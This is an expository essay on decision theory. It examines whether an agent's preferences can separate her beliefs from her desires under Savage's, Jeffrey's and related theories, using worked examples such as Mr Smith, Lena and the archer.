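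An unlimited range in one direction isn't enough to make the probabilities unique, and it may not even be a real feature of the agent's preferences. Suppose her desirabilities have no lower limit, and we set c to −0.1. A disaster worth −1,000,000 then has a desirability of −1,000,000 / 100,001, or just above −10, and its probability is 100,001 times as high. Nothing is now worse than −10. Broome points out that a transformation can also remove a limit that no proposition quite reaches. If an agent's desirabilities take every value strictly between −1 and 1, setting c to 1 removes the lower limit. He concludes that unbounded desirability needn't mean extreme desirability. Only a range that is unlimited in both directions stays unlimited under every transformation.

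Savage's theory doesn't allow utilities without an upper limit. If it did, we could toss a coin until it lands heads and assign an outcome worth at least 2^n to a first head on toss n. Each n would add at least 2^n × 1/2^n = 1 to the expected utility, so the total would be infinite. This is the St Petersburg paradox, and it arises because Savage's theory lets us attach any outcome to any event. Jeffrey's agent doesn't have to rank such bets, so her desirabilities can grow without limit as long as their probabilities shrink fast enough. In the coin game they do, so the average gain is finite.

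### Is an unlimited range plausible?

Broome finds this hard to judge, because no one has explained clearly what such preferences look like. The agent can't have a best or worst proposition, but lacking them isn't sufficient, as the agent with values strictly between −1 and 1 shows. Jeffrey gave a necessary and sufficient condition, which Broome calls "intuitively opaque". I suspect no condition could be very intuitive. To say that one prospect is a thousand times as far above T as another is below it, we have to balance a small chance of the good one against a larger chance of the bad one. That requires comparing the probabilities of unequally good propositions, and the ranking doesn't settle those comparisons.

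The condition also requires the agent to imagine ever greater disasters and windfalls. *Subjective naturalism in decision theory*, a forum post that favours Jeffrey's approach over Savage's, uses the word "austerity" for the principle that a theory should include only events the agent thinks genuinely possible. If we accept this principle, we can't add such disasters and windfalls to the theory just to fix her probabilities, because she must already think each of them possible. Broome needed everyone's preferences to be unbounded in a theorem about combining people's preferences, and he thought this at least assumed a large coincidence.

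In Jeffrey's theory, someone with unbounded desirabilities need not be willing to give up anything for a tiny chance of something wonderful. In the coin game, gains of more than 20 units account for only about a hundred-thousandth of the expected value of all the possible gains, so the player can ignore them for most purposes. But this is also a reason not to rely on them to make her probabilities unique. If the game ended without a prize after twenty tails, she would evaluate ordinary prospects almost exactly as before, yet c could lie anywhere between −1/20 and 1/20, and the probability of gaining one unit could be anything from 0.2375 to 0.2625. It seems more reasonable to expect her desirabilities to have a wide but limited range, which would fix her probabilities closely but not exactly.

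### The freedom compared with Savage's

Without state-independent utility, Savage's theory leaves far more freedom than Jeffrey's. With ten states, we can choose nine of the probabilities almost at will, and the tenth follows because they must add up to 1. In Jeffrey's theory, we can choose only c, however many propositions there are. If Nora finds her two raffle tickets equally good, they must stay equally likely to win in Jeffrey's theory, whereas Savage's theory without state-independence would let us make one of them almost certain to win.

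Jeffrey's theory leaves desires less settled in one respect. The accounts of Lena differ even on whether she wants promotion more than she wants to avoid demotion, so Baccelli's claim that choices essentially identify an agent's desires but not her beliefs doesn't hold for her. Her preferences alone determine neither her beliefs nor her desires, but together with either one they determine the other.

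How far we can move a probability in Jeffrey's theory also depends on what else the agent thinks could happen. We could raise Mr Smith's probability of his wife's survival from 1/2 to 2/3 because nothing he might learn was as bad as −3. If he also thought he might learn something as bad as −100, we could raise it to at most 0.505. In Savage's theory without state-independence, we could raise it to any value below 1, whatever else he feared.

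## Can more choices settle the split?

More choices of the same kind can't settle the split, because the rival belief–desire pairs in Savage's and Jeffrey's theories already imply the same choices wherever those theories apply. To separate the pairs, we need an option whose ranking depends on which pair is correct, and it is hard to find one that someone could actually choose.

A weaker form of the problem appears in real data, where choices are noisy. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026) fits a statistical model to language models' decisions. Choices under uncertainty can show quite precisely how closely a language model follows expected utility, but they give little information about its beliefs and utilities separately, because a change in one can almost make up for a change in the other. This observation about the fitted model doesn't prove that more data of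 this kind could never separate the two.

### Watching an agent learn

Suppose an agent who updates by conditionalization learns that an event E has happened. In Savage's theory, the original pair (P, u) then gives each state s in E the probability P(s)/P(E), and every other state zero. An act f now has an expected utility of

[1/P(E)] × sum over all states s in E of P(s) × u(f(s)).

A reweighted rival starts from different probabilities Q and offsets them with the utility v(x, s) = P(s) × u(x)/Q(s). After the same update, it gives the act an expected utility of

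[1/Q(E)] × sum over all states s in E of Q(s) × v(f(s), s) = [1/Q(E)] × sum over all states s in E of P(s) × u(f(s)).

The two results differ only by the factor P(E)/Q(E), which is the same for every act. Both pairs therefore predict the same choices after the agent learns E, as they did for Mr Smith after his wife's test result.

In Jeffrey's theory, once the agent has learned E, A can be true only if E is also true, so the new desirability of A is the old desirability of "A and E". She now prefers A to B exactly when she used to prefer "A and E" to "B and E". Any two pairs that fit her old ranking therefore give the same new ranking.

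Suppose Lena, whose ranking fitted both a pessimist and an optimist, hears a rumour that had a probability of 0.8 if she was going to be promoted and 0.4 if she wasn't. The pessimist's odds of promotion against demotion rise from 1:2 to 1:1, and the optimist's from 3:2 to 3:1. Both rank the rumour above keeping her post and below promotion (its desirability is 0.4 for the pessimist and 0.34 for the optimist). We can infer from her preferences that the rumour doubled her odds, but not what the odds were.

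So in both theories, an observer who knows the agent's old ranking and knows that she conditionalizes can't find out more about the split by waiting for her to learn something new.

### Agents who can influence events

The observer may learn more if the agent can also change the probabilities. *A Theory of Bayesian Decision Making* (Karni 2008) studies agents who choose both a bet and an action, such as a diet that lowers the risk of a heart attack. If two rival belief–desire pairs are updated on the same observation, they still rank all bets alike as long as the action stays the same. Their rankings can differ only when the agent compares actions that lead to different probabilities.

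Drèze proposed using such cases in 1961. Economists call them moral hazard and usually treat them as a nuisance. In Drèze's example, which Baccelli retells, we want to know how likely an archer thinks he is to hit a target. If we offer him $100 for a miss, he may miss on purpose, so we learn little about his aim from his willingness to take the bet. Drèze saw that the archer's influence also shows in his preferences. Suppose a coin toss will decide whether we pay him for a hit or for a miss. He would rather we tossed the coin before he shoots, because he could then aim accordingly. Someone with no influence over the result wouldn't care when we tossed it.

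Suppose the archer hits eight times in ten when he tries to hit and once in ten when he tries to miss, he knows this, and a dollar is worth the same to him whether he hits or misses. If we look only at bets for which he tries to hit, we could also say his probability of hitting is 0.88. To do this, we multiply the probability of a hit by 1.1 and that of a miss by 0.6, and divide the value of a dollar in each case by the same number. But when he tries to miss, these multipliers change the probability of a hit from 0.1 to 0.11 and that of a miss from 0.9 to 0.54, which add up to 0.65. If we scale these probabilities so that they add up to 1, every bet for which he tries to miss becomes about 1.54 times as valuable as before.

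That changes his choices. On the original account, $100 for a hit is worth 0.8 × 100 = 80 and $85 for a miss is worth 0.9 × 85 = 76.5, so he takes the bet on a hit. On the rival account, the first bet is still worth 80, but the second is worth about 118. A single choice between the two bets rules out one of the accounts. To keep all his choices the same, the multipliers h and m would have to satisfy both

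0.8h + 0.2m = 1 and 0.1h + 0.9m = 1,

and the only solution is h = m = 1, which changes nothing.

Baccelli proves a general version of this result. Suppose there are n states and the agent uses a finite list of probability vectors. Each vector gives a positive probability to every state, and the act determines which vector applies. Her influence is free, or at least costs the same however she uses it. A rival that lets utility vary with the state must multiply the probability of each state s by some number r(s). This number must be the same in every vector, since otherwise the utilities would also vary with the act. For the new probabilities to add up to 1, every vector p on the list must satisfy

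p(s₁) × r(s₁) + … + p(sₙ) × r(sₙ) = 1.

Setting every r(s) to 1 always works. If the list contains n linearly independent vectors, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others, this is the only solution, so no rival state-dependent pair fits her choices.

Baccelli gives two lists for three states. One leaves no rival and the other does.

| No rival | Rivals remain |
|---|---|
| (1/6, 1/3, 1/2) | (1/6, 1/3, 1/2) |
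| (5/8, 1/8, 1/4) | (1/8, 1/2, 3/8) |
| (3/10, 1/10, 3/5) | (1/12, 2/3, 1/4) |

For the vectors on the right, the three equations become

r₁ + 2r₂ + 3r₃ = 6, r₁ + 4r₂ + 3r₃ = 8 and r₁ + 8r₂ + 3r₃ = 12.

They imply that r₂ = 1, but they require only that r₁ + 3r₃ = 4. Setting r₁ = 2 and r₃ = 2/3 gives Baccelli's rival list: (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), (1/4, 1/2, 1/4) and (1/6, 2/3, 1/6). This is possible because the third state is three times as likely as the first in all the original vectors. The agent can make the second state more or less likely, but she can't change the odds between the other two, so her choices fix her probabilities for the second state but not those odds.

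For the vectors on the left, the equations are

r₁ + 2r₂ + 3r₃ = 6, 5r₁ + r₂ + 2r₃ = 8 and 3r₁ + r₂ + 6r₃ = 10,

and only r₁ = r₂ = r₃ = 1 satisfies them all.

Karni also uses influence to find payoffs of constant value, which Savage had to assume. In his example, someone chooses a diet and an insurance policy after a cholesterol test. Normally the test result affects how attractive the diet is, because the diet's effect on her health depends on the result. But suppose her policy paid enough after a heart attack to leave her exactly as well off as if she hadn't had one. Then, whatever the test result, she would consider only how much trouble the diet was. If we find a policy under which test results never change how she compares diets, we have found a payoff of constant value. This works only if the diet is equally troublesome whether or not she falls ill, as Karni assumes. It also requires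 that some sum of money could make up for a heart attack.

Methods based on influence apply only to events that the person can influence. They may reveal what an archer believes about his aim or a patient about her health, but not what Mr Smith in the waiting room believes about the operation, because he has no influence on it. Baccelli makes the same point about an expert on the national economy.

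### When utility varies with the act

The archer's choices ruled out the rival only because we assumed that the value of a dollar to him didn't depend on which bet he had taken. Baccelli shows what can happen without this assumption. Take an agent who satisfies Savage's postulates, gives three states the probabilities 1/5, 3/5 and 1/5, and values x dollars at x. An act that pays $49, $25 and $1 in the three states has an expected utility of

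1/5 × 49 + 3/5 × 25 + 1/5 × 1 = 25,

so it is worth exactly as much to her as a certain $25.

Now suppose that, for this act alone, her probabilities are 12/35, 17/35 and 6/35 and the utility of x dollars is √x. The expected utility is

12/35 × 7 + 17/35 × 5 + 6/35 × 1 = 5.

Since √25 = 5, the act is again worth a certain $25. Another act pays $2, $2 and $32, and is worth $8 on the original account. It is still worth $8 if we use the probabilities 0, 1/2 and 1/2 and the utility log₂ x, because 1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 5 = 3 = log₂ 8. We can do the same for every act. The agent's choices don't change as long as each act is still worth the same certain sum.

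Baccelli suggests an interpretation from the economics of employment. A manager can work to make the profitable states more likely, but the work is unpleasant, and how much she does depends on what she stands to gain. In the example of $49, $25 and $1, the probability of the best payoff is 0.34 instead of 0.20, and the changed utility function reflects how unpleasant her effort is. If the benefit of the effort and its unpleasantness cancel exactly, she behaves like someone who has no influence over the states. Her choices satisfy Savage's postulates, and the observer still can't separate her beliefs from her desires. Her attitude to risk is also unsettled, because the same choices fit both a risk-neutral person and a risk-averse one, whereas it stayed the same when we reweighted utility only by state.

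In his paper on influence, Baccelli defends the assumption by arguing that utility has no clear meaning if its dependence on the state varies from act to act. This seems right for the archer, who can miss about as easily as he can hit. It is less convincing for the manager, because her effort is an obvious reason for utility to vary with the act. If we can observe how hard she works, we can count the disutility of effort separately, as Karni does with the diet. We can't make this correction in Drèze's theory, because it doesn't specify how the agent exerts her influence.

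### Stipulating the probabilities

We can ask Mr Smith what he would prefer if the operation's chances were different, even though we can't give him influence over it. Karni and Schmeidler (1980), in *An Expected Utility Theory for State-Dependent Preferences*, do this with prize-state lotteries, which attach stated chances to combinations of a prize and a state. Their example is a football fan who can go to an open stadium or watch the match on television. If the stated chance of rain is 15 percent, going to the stadium is a lottery with a 15 percent chance of watching there in the rain and an 85 percent chance of watching there in good weather. Even before hearing a forecast, the fan can say, for example, that he would go only if the chance of rain were below 10 percent. Because the option includes the chances, his answer depends on how much he dislikes getting wet, not on how likely he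 thinks rain is.

The method first finds state-values from ordinary bets, then finds utilities from prize-state lotteries, and finally divides one by the other. For the downhearted Mr Smith, x dollars have a state-value of x/2 if his wife survives and x/4 if she dies. Now suppose we ask him to compare

- an even chance of "$50 and she survives" or "$0 and she dies", and
- an even chance of "$0 and she survives" or "$100 and she dies".

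His wife's chances are the same in both lotteries, so his feelings about her survival don't favour either. He is indifferent between them because $100 without her is worth as much to him as $50 with her. His utilities for x dollars are therefore x if she survives and x/2 if she dies. Dividing the state-values by these utilities gives 1/2 in both states, which matches his beliefs. The man who thinks she has a two-thirds chance and would enjoy money just as much without her would prefer the lottery with the $100. Dividing the state-values by his utilities gives probabilities in the ratio 1/2 to 1/4, or 2/3 and 1/3.

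This works only if Mr Smith evaluates money the same way in his real bets and in the imaginary lotteries. Karni and Schmeidler's consistency axiom therefore requires the two rankings to agree within each state. Suppose two acts differ only in what he gets if his wife dies. If he prefers one, he must still prefer it after we stipulate chances for the states, as long as no state gets a chance of zero. The reverse must also hold unless her death is a null event. The axiom doesn't require his preferences in one state to resemble those in another. The ascetic husband, who wants less money if his wife dies, satisfies it as long as he also wants less in that state in the imaginary lotteries.

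Both rankings must also satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms. The state-value w and the utility u then represent the same preferences over lotteries within each non-null state, so they can differ only in their unit and zero:

w(x, s) = c(s) × u(x, s) + d(s), with c(s) > 0.

The probability of a state s is c(s) divided by the sum of c over all states, with c(s) set to zero for null states. Karni and Schmeidler prove that this probability is unique if, in every state, the agent prefers some prizes to others in the imaginary lotteries. Utility is then unique up to the choice of unit and zero, even though it may vary with the state. *An expected utility theory for state-dependent preferences* (2016) generalizes the result.

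The condition about prizes excludes the devastated husband, who wouldn't care about money if his wife died. We still can't find his probability of her death, but we can avoid reporting that he thinks it impossible. Neither he nor a man who thought it impossible would care how much a real bet paid if she died. But if a lottery stipulated a chance of her death, only the second man would prefer "$100 and she dies" to "$0 and she dies".

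Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane prove a similar theorem using hypothetical acts in which an auxiliary experiment, such as a coin toss, determines both the prize and the state. Such acts could show which currency Ada values constantly. Suppose a fair coin will set the exchange rate at 100 or 150 yen to the dollar, and Ada can choose to receive a dollar if the rate is 100 or a dollar if it is 150. She will be indifferent if dollars have constant value for her, but will prefer the dollar at 150 if yen do.

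Schmeidler, Karni and Vind (1983), in *On State Dependent Preferences and Subjective Probabilities*, require less. They use preferences under a single stipulated distribution, again with a consistency axiom, and get unique probabilities if the agent takes that distribution at face value. Wakker (1987), in *Subjective Probabilities for State Dependent Continuous Utility*, extends their method to outcomes that aren't lotteries. But Baccelli reports a later proof that a single distribution isn't enough to identify the agent's beliefs. The archer's case suggests why. If Mr Smith treated every stated chance of 1/2 as if it were 2/3, his preferences among the even-chance lotteries would fit a different set of utilities, and we wouldn't notice. With several different distributions, one set of multipliers no longer works for all of them.

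*An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility* (2026) reaches a similar result for decisions about treatment, where utility may depend on what would have happened under another treatment. For example, a doctor may see less value in giving a drug to a patient who would have recovered without it. If she compares treatments under only one probability distribution, different pairs of utilities and probabilities fit her preferences. Even if we know the probabilities, we can't compare her utilities between patients who differ in how they would respond to treatment. Comparing treatments under several distributions narrows the possibilities further.

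### Choosing between beliefs

The comparisons across distributions are also the hardest to interpret. Baccelli distinguishes three cases. If two prize-state lotteries both have the chances Mr Smith actually believes, he is comparing ordinary acts. If they share some other chances, his preference could mean that he would choose one of them if he held those beliefs, as the football fan would after hearing a forecast. But if the two lotteries give his wife different chances of survival, no choice corresponds to his preference, because he would have to choose between beliefs. In the simplest such comparison, "$100 and she survives" against "$0 and she dies", he would have to be certain both that she will live and that she will die.

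Savage's reply to Aumann required impossible options, but here only the choice between the options is impossible. Karni and Schmeidler admit that it is "hard to imagine an actual situation involving this kind of choice", but reply that people do sometimes choose between different chances. For example, someone who cancels a flight in bad weather and travels by land changes his chances of survival, and so reveals a preference between lotteries with different probabilities.

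This is a good reply for travellers and archers because they can influence events, but we needed hypothetical preferences for people who can't. Mr Smith can tell us how he would rank the lotteries, and the consistency axiom lets us check his answers against his real bets within each state. But we can't check what his answers imply about the value of a dollar in one state compared with the other, which is what we wanted to know.

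A stipulated lottery between promotion and demotion would also tell the two accounts of Lena apart, and a single answer would be enough because Jeffrey's theory leaves only one number free. The pessimist would find the lottery as good as keeping her post if the chance of promotion were 1/3, while the optimist would need a chance of 0.6. But the stipulated chances may differ from the probabilities Lena herself assigns.

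Tsakas (2022), in *Belief identification with state-dependent utilities*, tries to avoid impossible choices by asking about something else. He looks for a proxy, an event in which the agent has no stake once we hold the original state fixed. He then measures the agent's beliefs about the proxy given each state. Suppose a hospital chose one of two operating theatres for Mrs Smith by tossing a fair coin, and Mr Smith doesn't care which it was except as it affects her survival. We offer him bets on the theatre that count only if she survives, and others that count only if she dies. Within each group, a dollar has the same value whichever theatre it was, so his grief can't distort the bets. Say they show that he gives the better theatre a probability of 0.6 if she survives and 0.4 if she dies. If he also gives it a probability of 0.5 overall, then his probability p of her survival must satisfy

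0.6p + 0.4 × (1 − p) = 0.5,

so p is 1/2.

In this example, the missing information comes from the fair coin. A man with a probability of 2/3 could make all the same bets if he gave the better theatre a probability of 0.53 overall. That may be a strange opinion about a coin toss, but we can't exclude it using Mr Smith's bets alone, because we can reweight a larger set of states just as we reweighted the smaller one. To exclude it, we have to assume that he gives the coin even chances, which is still an assumption about his beliefs, though much easier to accept than the assumption that a dollar is worth as much to him after his wife's death.

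### Agents who don't maximize expected utility

Baccelli argued in 2015 that no set of choices could fully solve the problem if the agent has no influence on events. He later found that this was too pessimistic for some agents who don't follow expected utility. One alternative is maxmin expected utility, in which the agent has a set of probability functions and values each act by the lowest expected utility that any of them gives it. Suppose Nora thinks the probability of rain on Saturday could be anything from 0.3 to 0.5. She uses 0.3 to value a bet on rain and 0.5 to value a bet on dry weather, because these are the worst cases for each bet.

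Her probabilities therefore vary with the act, like the archer's, although she can't influence the weather. If we multiply the probability of rain by r and that of dry weather by d, we need

0.3r + 0.7d = 1 and 0.5r + 0.5d = 1,

and again the only solution is r = d = 1.

Her trades show why this works. Suppose she will receive some money if it rains and some if it doesn't, and a dollar is worth the same to her in both states. When the rainy amount is larger, she needs at least 0.7/0.3, or about $2.33, more in the rain to give up a dollar in dry weather. When the dry amount is larger, she trades one for one. The rate therefore changes where the two amounts are equal. If rain halved the value of money to her, the rate would change where the rainy amount was twice the dry one. The point where the rate changes thus shows which payoffs she finds equally good. Someone with a single probability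 function and the same attitude to money would trade at one rate throughout, so their trades would not show this.

Baccelli shows that most other theories in the field also let probabilities vary with the act, so his proposition applies to them when the probabilities vary enough. His assumptions therefore rule out two views common among specialists, that the problem affects every theory of choice equally and that only influence can solve it. Drèze's model makes the same predictions as a theory in which the agent values each act by the best case instead of the worst, so an observer couldn't tell someone who improves his chances from an optimist who does nothing to improve them.

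These results still require that utility not vary with the act, and they don't help with an agent who satisfies all of Savage's postulates. They also depend on what the agent believes. If Nora had a single probability instead of a range, her trades would no longer contain the clue.

Hill (2019), in *A Non-Bayesian Theory of State-Dependent Utility*, obtains a unique set of probability functions even when utility varies with the state. He takes the best and worst outcomes available in each state and assumes that mixtures of the two have the same value in every state. This assumption has testable consequences for someone like Nora, because the rate at which she trades must change at those mixtures, but it has none for someone with a single probability function. The cautious Mr Smith, for example, thinks his wife has an even chance of survival, and $100 has a utility of 100 for him if she lives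 and 10 if she dies. If we treat $100 as equally good in both states, and $0 likewise, his bets imply that her survival has a probability of 10/11. Savage's method gave no probability for Mr Smith, whereas this method gives one that he doesn't hold.

Even a unique set of probabilities may not represent only beliefs. Nora may think that the chance of rain is between 0.3 and 0.5 and always assume the worst. Suppose instead that she thinks it is between 0.2 and 0.6 and gives the worst case a weight of 3/4 and the best case a weight of 1/4. She then uses a chance of rain of 3/4 × 0.2 + 1/4 × 0.6 = 0.3 for a bet on rain, and 3/4 × 0.6 + 1/4 × 0.2 = 0.5 for a bet on dry weather, so she makes the same choices as before. Baccelli accepts that the sets of probabilities in such theories seem to combine what an agent believes with how much she dislikes uncertainty. We can find a unique set for Nora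 if we assume that she always expects the worst, but we can't tell from her bets whether she does.

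## Does it help to add judgements of likelihood?

Judgements of likelihood do help. If we accept an agent's judgements as data, enough of them will determine her probabilities, and her preferences then determine her utilities. But we then give up deriving belief from preference alone, which Ramsey, de Finetti and Savage had hoped to do.

### Likelihood as a basic notion

Savage defined "more likely" in terms of bets. The statistician Morris DeGroot, in *Optimal Statistical Decisions* (1970), instead treats the relation "at least as likely as" as basic and states axioms for it. The ranking must be complete and transitive, and adding the same event to both sides must not change the order, provided that event can't occur together with either of the two being compared. If Nora thinks ticket 1 is more likely to win than ticket 2, she must also think "ticket 1 or ticket 3" more likely than "ticket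 2 or ticket 3".

DeGroot also assumes that the agent can compare any event with the results of an ideal random experiment, such as spinning a pointer that is equally likely to stop anywhere on a dial. The probability of an event is the share of the dial that she judges exactly as likely as the event. The downhearted Mr Smith, who thinks his wife has an even chance, matches her survival with half the dial. This comparison involves no prize, so it doesn't matter that a dollar would be worth less to him as a widower. Dividing his state-values for x dollars (x/2 if she survives and x/4 if she dies) by 1/2 then gives the correct utilities, x and x/2.

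Without the dial, a likelihood ranking may be too coarse to determine a unique set of probabilities. Elliott, in *The Qualitative Grounds of Quantitative Confidence*, points out that probabilities of 3/6, 2/6 and 1/6 for three states produce the same ranking of events as 4/8, 3/8 and 1/8. Preferences can help tell these apart. Suppose the prizes are equally spaced in utility and have the same value in every state. Someone with the first set of probabilities values a one-step improvement in the prize in the first state exactly as much as a three-step improvement in the third. With the second set, she would need a four-step improvement in the third. Elliott proves a theorem in which the likelihood and preference rankings together yield a unique probability function, even in cases where the likelihood ranking alone would not.

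One of Elliott's axioms says that an agent would rather stake a prize on E than on F exactly when she thinks E is likelier. Savage made this true by definition, but here it can be false, as it is for Mr Smith. A $100 bet on his wife's survival is worth 50 to him. A $100 bet on drawing one of six marked cards out of ten is worth 0.6 × 75 = 45, because it may pay out after her death, when money is worth less to him. He therefore bets on her survival, although he thinks a marked card is likelier. His bets satisfy all of Savage's postulates, so we can tell that dollar bets misrepresent his beliefs only if we also know which event he thinks is likelier.

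### Joyce's two rankings

The philosopher James Joyce makes a similar addition to Jeffrey's theory in *The Foundations of Causal Decision Theory* (1999). His agent ranks propositions by preference and also by comparative confidence, which records which propositions she thinks at least as likely as others. Her preferences satisfy Bolker's axioms. For the confidence ranking, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions conditions that the statistician Villegas proposed in 1964. They resemble DeGroot's but replace the dial with a continuity condition. In an atomless algebra, only one probability function fits a ranking that satisfies them.

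The two rankings must also agree with each other. Preferences already show which of two equally good propositions an agent thinks likelier, as with Nora's raffle tickets. Suppose A and B are equally good, C is worse, and no two of the three can be true together. Then the agent must be at least as confident of A as of B exactly when she likes "A or C" at least as much as "B or C". If the rankings meet these conditions, the theorem guarantees that exactly one probability function represents her confidence and, together with a utility function, her preferences. The utility function is fixed except for its unit and zero.

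It may seem surprising that a link between equally good propositions is enough. Let (P, U) be any pair that fits her preferences, with the desirability of T set at 0, and let Q be the probability function that fits her confidence ranking. Write k(A) for the ratio Q(A)/P(A). Because the rankings agree about equally good propositions, k must be the same for all propositions of the same desirability. For exclusive A and B, the probabilities in Q add up, so

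k(A or B) = [P(A) × k(A) + P(B) × k(B)] / [P(A) + P(B)].

This is the same averaging rule that desirability follows, so k must be a straight-line function of desirability. Since k(T) is 1, we have k(A) = 1 + cU(A) for some constant c. Q is therefore one of the probability functions that Bolker's uniqueness theorem already allowed, and the confidence ranking only has to determine c.

For Lena, the probability of promotion is 0.25 + 0.5c and that of demotion is 0.5 − 0.5c, where c can be anything between −0.5 and 1. If she judges demotion more likely than promotion, c must be below 0.25, which rules out half the range, including the optimist's value of 0.4. This also means she wants promotion more than she wants to avoid demotion, because the two desires are equally strong at c = 0.25.

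Further judgements narrow the range. Lena's preferences already give every sequence of three tosses of an unrelated fair coin a probability of 1/8. If she thinks demotion is less likely than getting one of five particular sequences, its probability is below 0.625, so c is above −0.25. Comparisons with longer sequences would narrow the range as much as we like. If she judges demotion exactly as likely as heads, c is 0, and every other probability and desirability follows. In Savage's theory without state-independent utility, we would need nine exact judgements for ten states.

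### Adding conditionals

In *A representation theorem for a decision theory with conditionals* (1998), the philosopher Richard Bradley still uses only preferences as data but gives the agent more to rank. He adds propositions such as "if Lena isn't promoted, she keeps her post" to Jeffrey's theory, and proves that preferences over the larger set determine a unique probability function, and a utility function that is unique up to the choice of unit and zero.

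Introductory logic treats this conditional as equivalent to "Lena is promoted or keeps her post", which she already ranks. Bradley needs it to mean something else. With T at 0, the rule in Bradley (2006), in *A Unified Bayesian Decision Theory*, gives "if X then Y" a desirability of

P(X) × [U(X and Y) − U(X)].

On the pessimistic account, Lena has a 0.75 chance of not being promoted. Not being promoted has a desirability of −0.67 and keeping her post has a desirability of 0, so the conditional is worth 0.75 × 0.67 = 0.5. Her prospects would be worth the same if demotion became impossible but her chance of promotion stayed at 0.25. Learning that she will be promoted or keep her post would instead raise that chance to 0.5. The conditional works like one of Savage's acts, with promotion as the outcome in one event and her present post in the other.

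On the optimistic account, the conditional is also worth 0.55 × 0.91 = 0.5, but other propositions differ in value between the two accounts. "She is promoted, or she is demoted and an unrelated coin lands heads" is worth 0.5 to the pessimist and 0.42 to the optimist, so the pessimist is indifferent between this proposition and the conditional, while the optimist prefers the conditional.

The method doesn't require any outcome to have the same value in every state. Lena also doesn't have to choose between different beliefs, as some hypothetical preferences required, because she judges every conditional from her present opinions. But Bradley makes other strong assumptions. He accepts Adams' Thesis, that the degree of belief in "if X then Y" should be the probability of Y given X. The philosopher David Lewis and others proved that ordinary propositions can't in general satisfy this thesis, so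 Bradley gives conditionals a different logic. He also assumes that some propositions are neutral and half-credible, much as Ramsey did, and that some further condition can always offset the difference in desirability between two prospects.

An observer must also know that Lena understands conditionals in Bradley's way. If she is a pessimist but takes "if I'm not promoted, I keep my post" to mean "I'm promoted or I keep my post", the conditional is worth 1 to her. She then prefers it to the proposition about the coin, and an observer who assumed Bradley's reading would mistake her for an optimist.

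### Ranking news after different choices

Samet and Schmeidler add another kind of ranking, which they call a desirability relation. Once someone has chosen an act, she can rank events by how good it would be to learn that they had happened. A single ranking of this kind doesn't determine her probabilities. But they prove that, for a suitable family of acts, only one probability function fits all the rankings, and utility is again unique up to the choice of unit and zero.

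In their example, an author submitting a paper can send a theoretical or an applied version, and one of three referees will read it.

| | Alice | Bob | Carol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theoretical version | rejects | asks for revision | accepts |
| Applied version | asks for revision | rejects | accepts |

She thinks each of the three referees is equally likely to have the paper, and she assigns utilities of 0, 1/2 and 1 to rejection, revision and acceptance. If she has sent the theoretical version, her ranking of the news also fits probabilities of 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2 for Alice, Bob and Carol, with a utility of 3/4 for revision. On both accounts, learning that Bob has the paper is exactly as good as learning nothing.

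Now suppose she sends the applied version instead. On the original account, learning that Alice has the paper is worth 1/2, the same as learning nothing. On the rival account, it is worth 3/4, while learning nothing is worth 1/6 × 3/4 + 1/3 × 0 + 1/2 × 1 = 0.625, so the news would please her. If it doesn't, we can reject the rival account. Each ranking fixes the probability of neutral news, and changing the act changes which referee's name is neutral news.

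This works only if her choice of version doesn't affect how likely she thinks each referee is. We must also know how she would rank the news after a choice she didn't make, and she can't reveal this ranking by choosing a referee. Samet and Schmeidler accept this and describe desirability as a mental attitude, a comparative version of "I wish that".

### Do the remedies assume what they were meant to show?

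A critic could say that these theorems assume the beliefs they are meant to derive. For probability, this is true of DeGroot and Joyce. Their likelihood rankings determine the probabilities without any use of preferences, so they don't help reduce belief to preference. Bradley doesn't use a separate likelihood ranking, but he assumes that the agent values conditionals in a way that depends on her probabilities. Samet and Schmeidler assume that her beliefs stay the same across acts.

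The objection is less serious if we only want to measure both attitudes. Savage also had to add an assumption, that some outcome has constant value. Mr Smith's opinion of his wife's chances seems a better starting point, because it is what we wanted to know and he can probably tell us. In Jeffrey's theory we also need very little from the second ranking, since one exact judgement can be enough to fix both attitudes.

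Joyce would reject the demand behind the objection. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thinks we shouldn't expect reasonable conditions on preferences to determine a unique probability function, and that Savage gets one only by imposing conditions that are too strong. The encyclopedia also reports an argument by Eriksson and Hájek against defining likelihood by preference. Someone indifferent between all outcomes would have no reason to bet on one event rather than another, but could still think rain more likely than snow. If beliefs can't be reduced to preferences, a theory of the two may start with judgements of likelihood as well as preferences. *Decision Theory with a Human Face* (Bradley 2015) takes this approach, building on Joyce's work.

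But we shouldn't separate belief from choice entirely. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* considers the view that a degree of belief is just the intensity of a feeling. If so, it is hard to see why the feeling should obey the laws of probability, respond to evidence or guide what anyone does. Joyce's theory avoids this problem by requiring confidence to agree with preference wherever preference already shows which proposition is more likely. For example, Lena can't claim to be 90 percent sure of keeping her post, because every pair that fits her preferences gives it a probability of 0.25.

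### Evidence of what someone thinks likely

Samet and Schmeidler observe that people seldom bet but often say that one thing is likelier than another. Mrs Smith could ask her husband about her chances. But his answer is also an act, and he may have reasons for it other than its truth. If he says "two in three", he may believe it, or he may think her chances are even and want to comfort her. If we treat his answer as one more choice, we still can't separate his beliefs from his desires.

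Paying Mr Smith for accuracy doesn't remove the problem. Suppose he reports a probability q that she survives, and we pay him 100 × [1 − (1 − q)²] dollars if she does and 100 × (1 − q²) dollars if she doesn't. Someone who values dollars equally in both cases does best by reporting his true probability. Mr Smith thinks her survival and death equally likely but values each dollar half as much if she dies, so he does best by reporting 2/3, the same wrong figure that Savage's method gave.

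So we have to assume he is sincere. This is an assumption about his desires, but we can often support it. For instance, we could ask what he told a colleague when he had no one to comfort.

In Lena's case, we can also check her statements against her preferences, which fix the total probability of promotion and demotion at 0.75. If she says that each has a probability of 0.45, her statements can't both be right. But we can't detect a consistent pretence this way, because she passes the check if she pretends to be the optimist and reports 0.45 and 0.30.

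A person's reasoning and perception give us evidence of their beliefs that depends less on what they want to tell us. If Mr Smith has written in his private notes that half of similar patients survived and that nothing sets his wife apart, we have good reason to think he gives her an even chance of surviving. If Ada has just read on a screen that the exchange rate is 150, we can infer that she is nearly certain of it, without asking which currency has a constant value for her. In both cases we assume that people form opinions from evidence in a recognisable way, which is an assumption about belief rather than desire.

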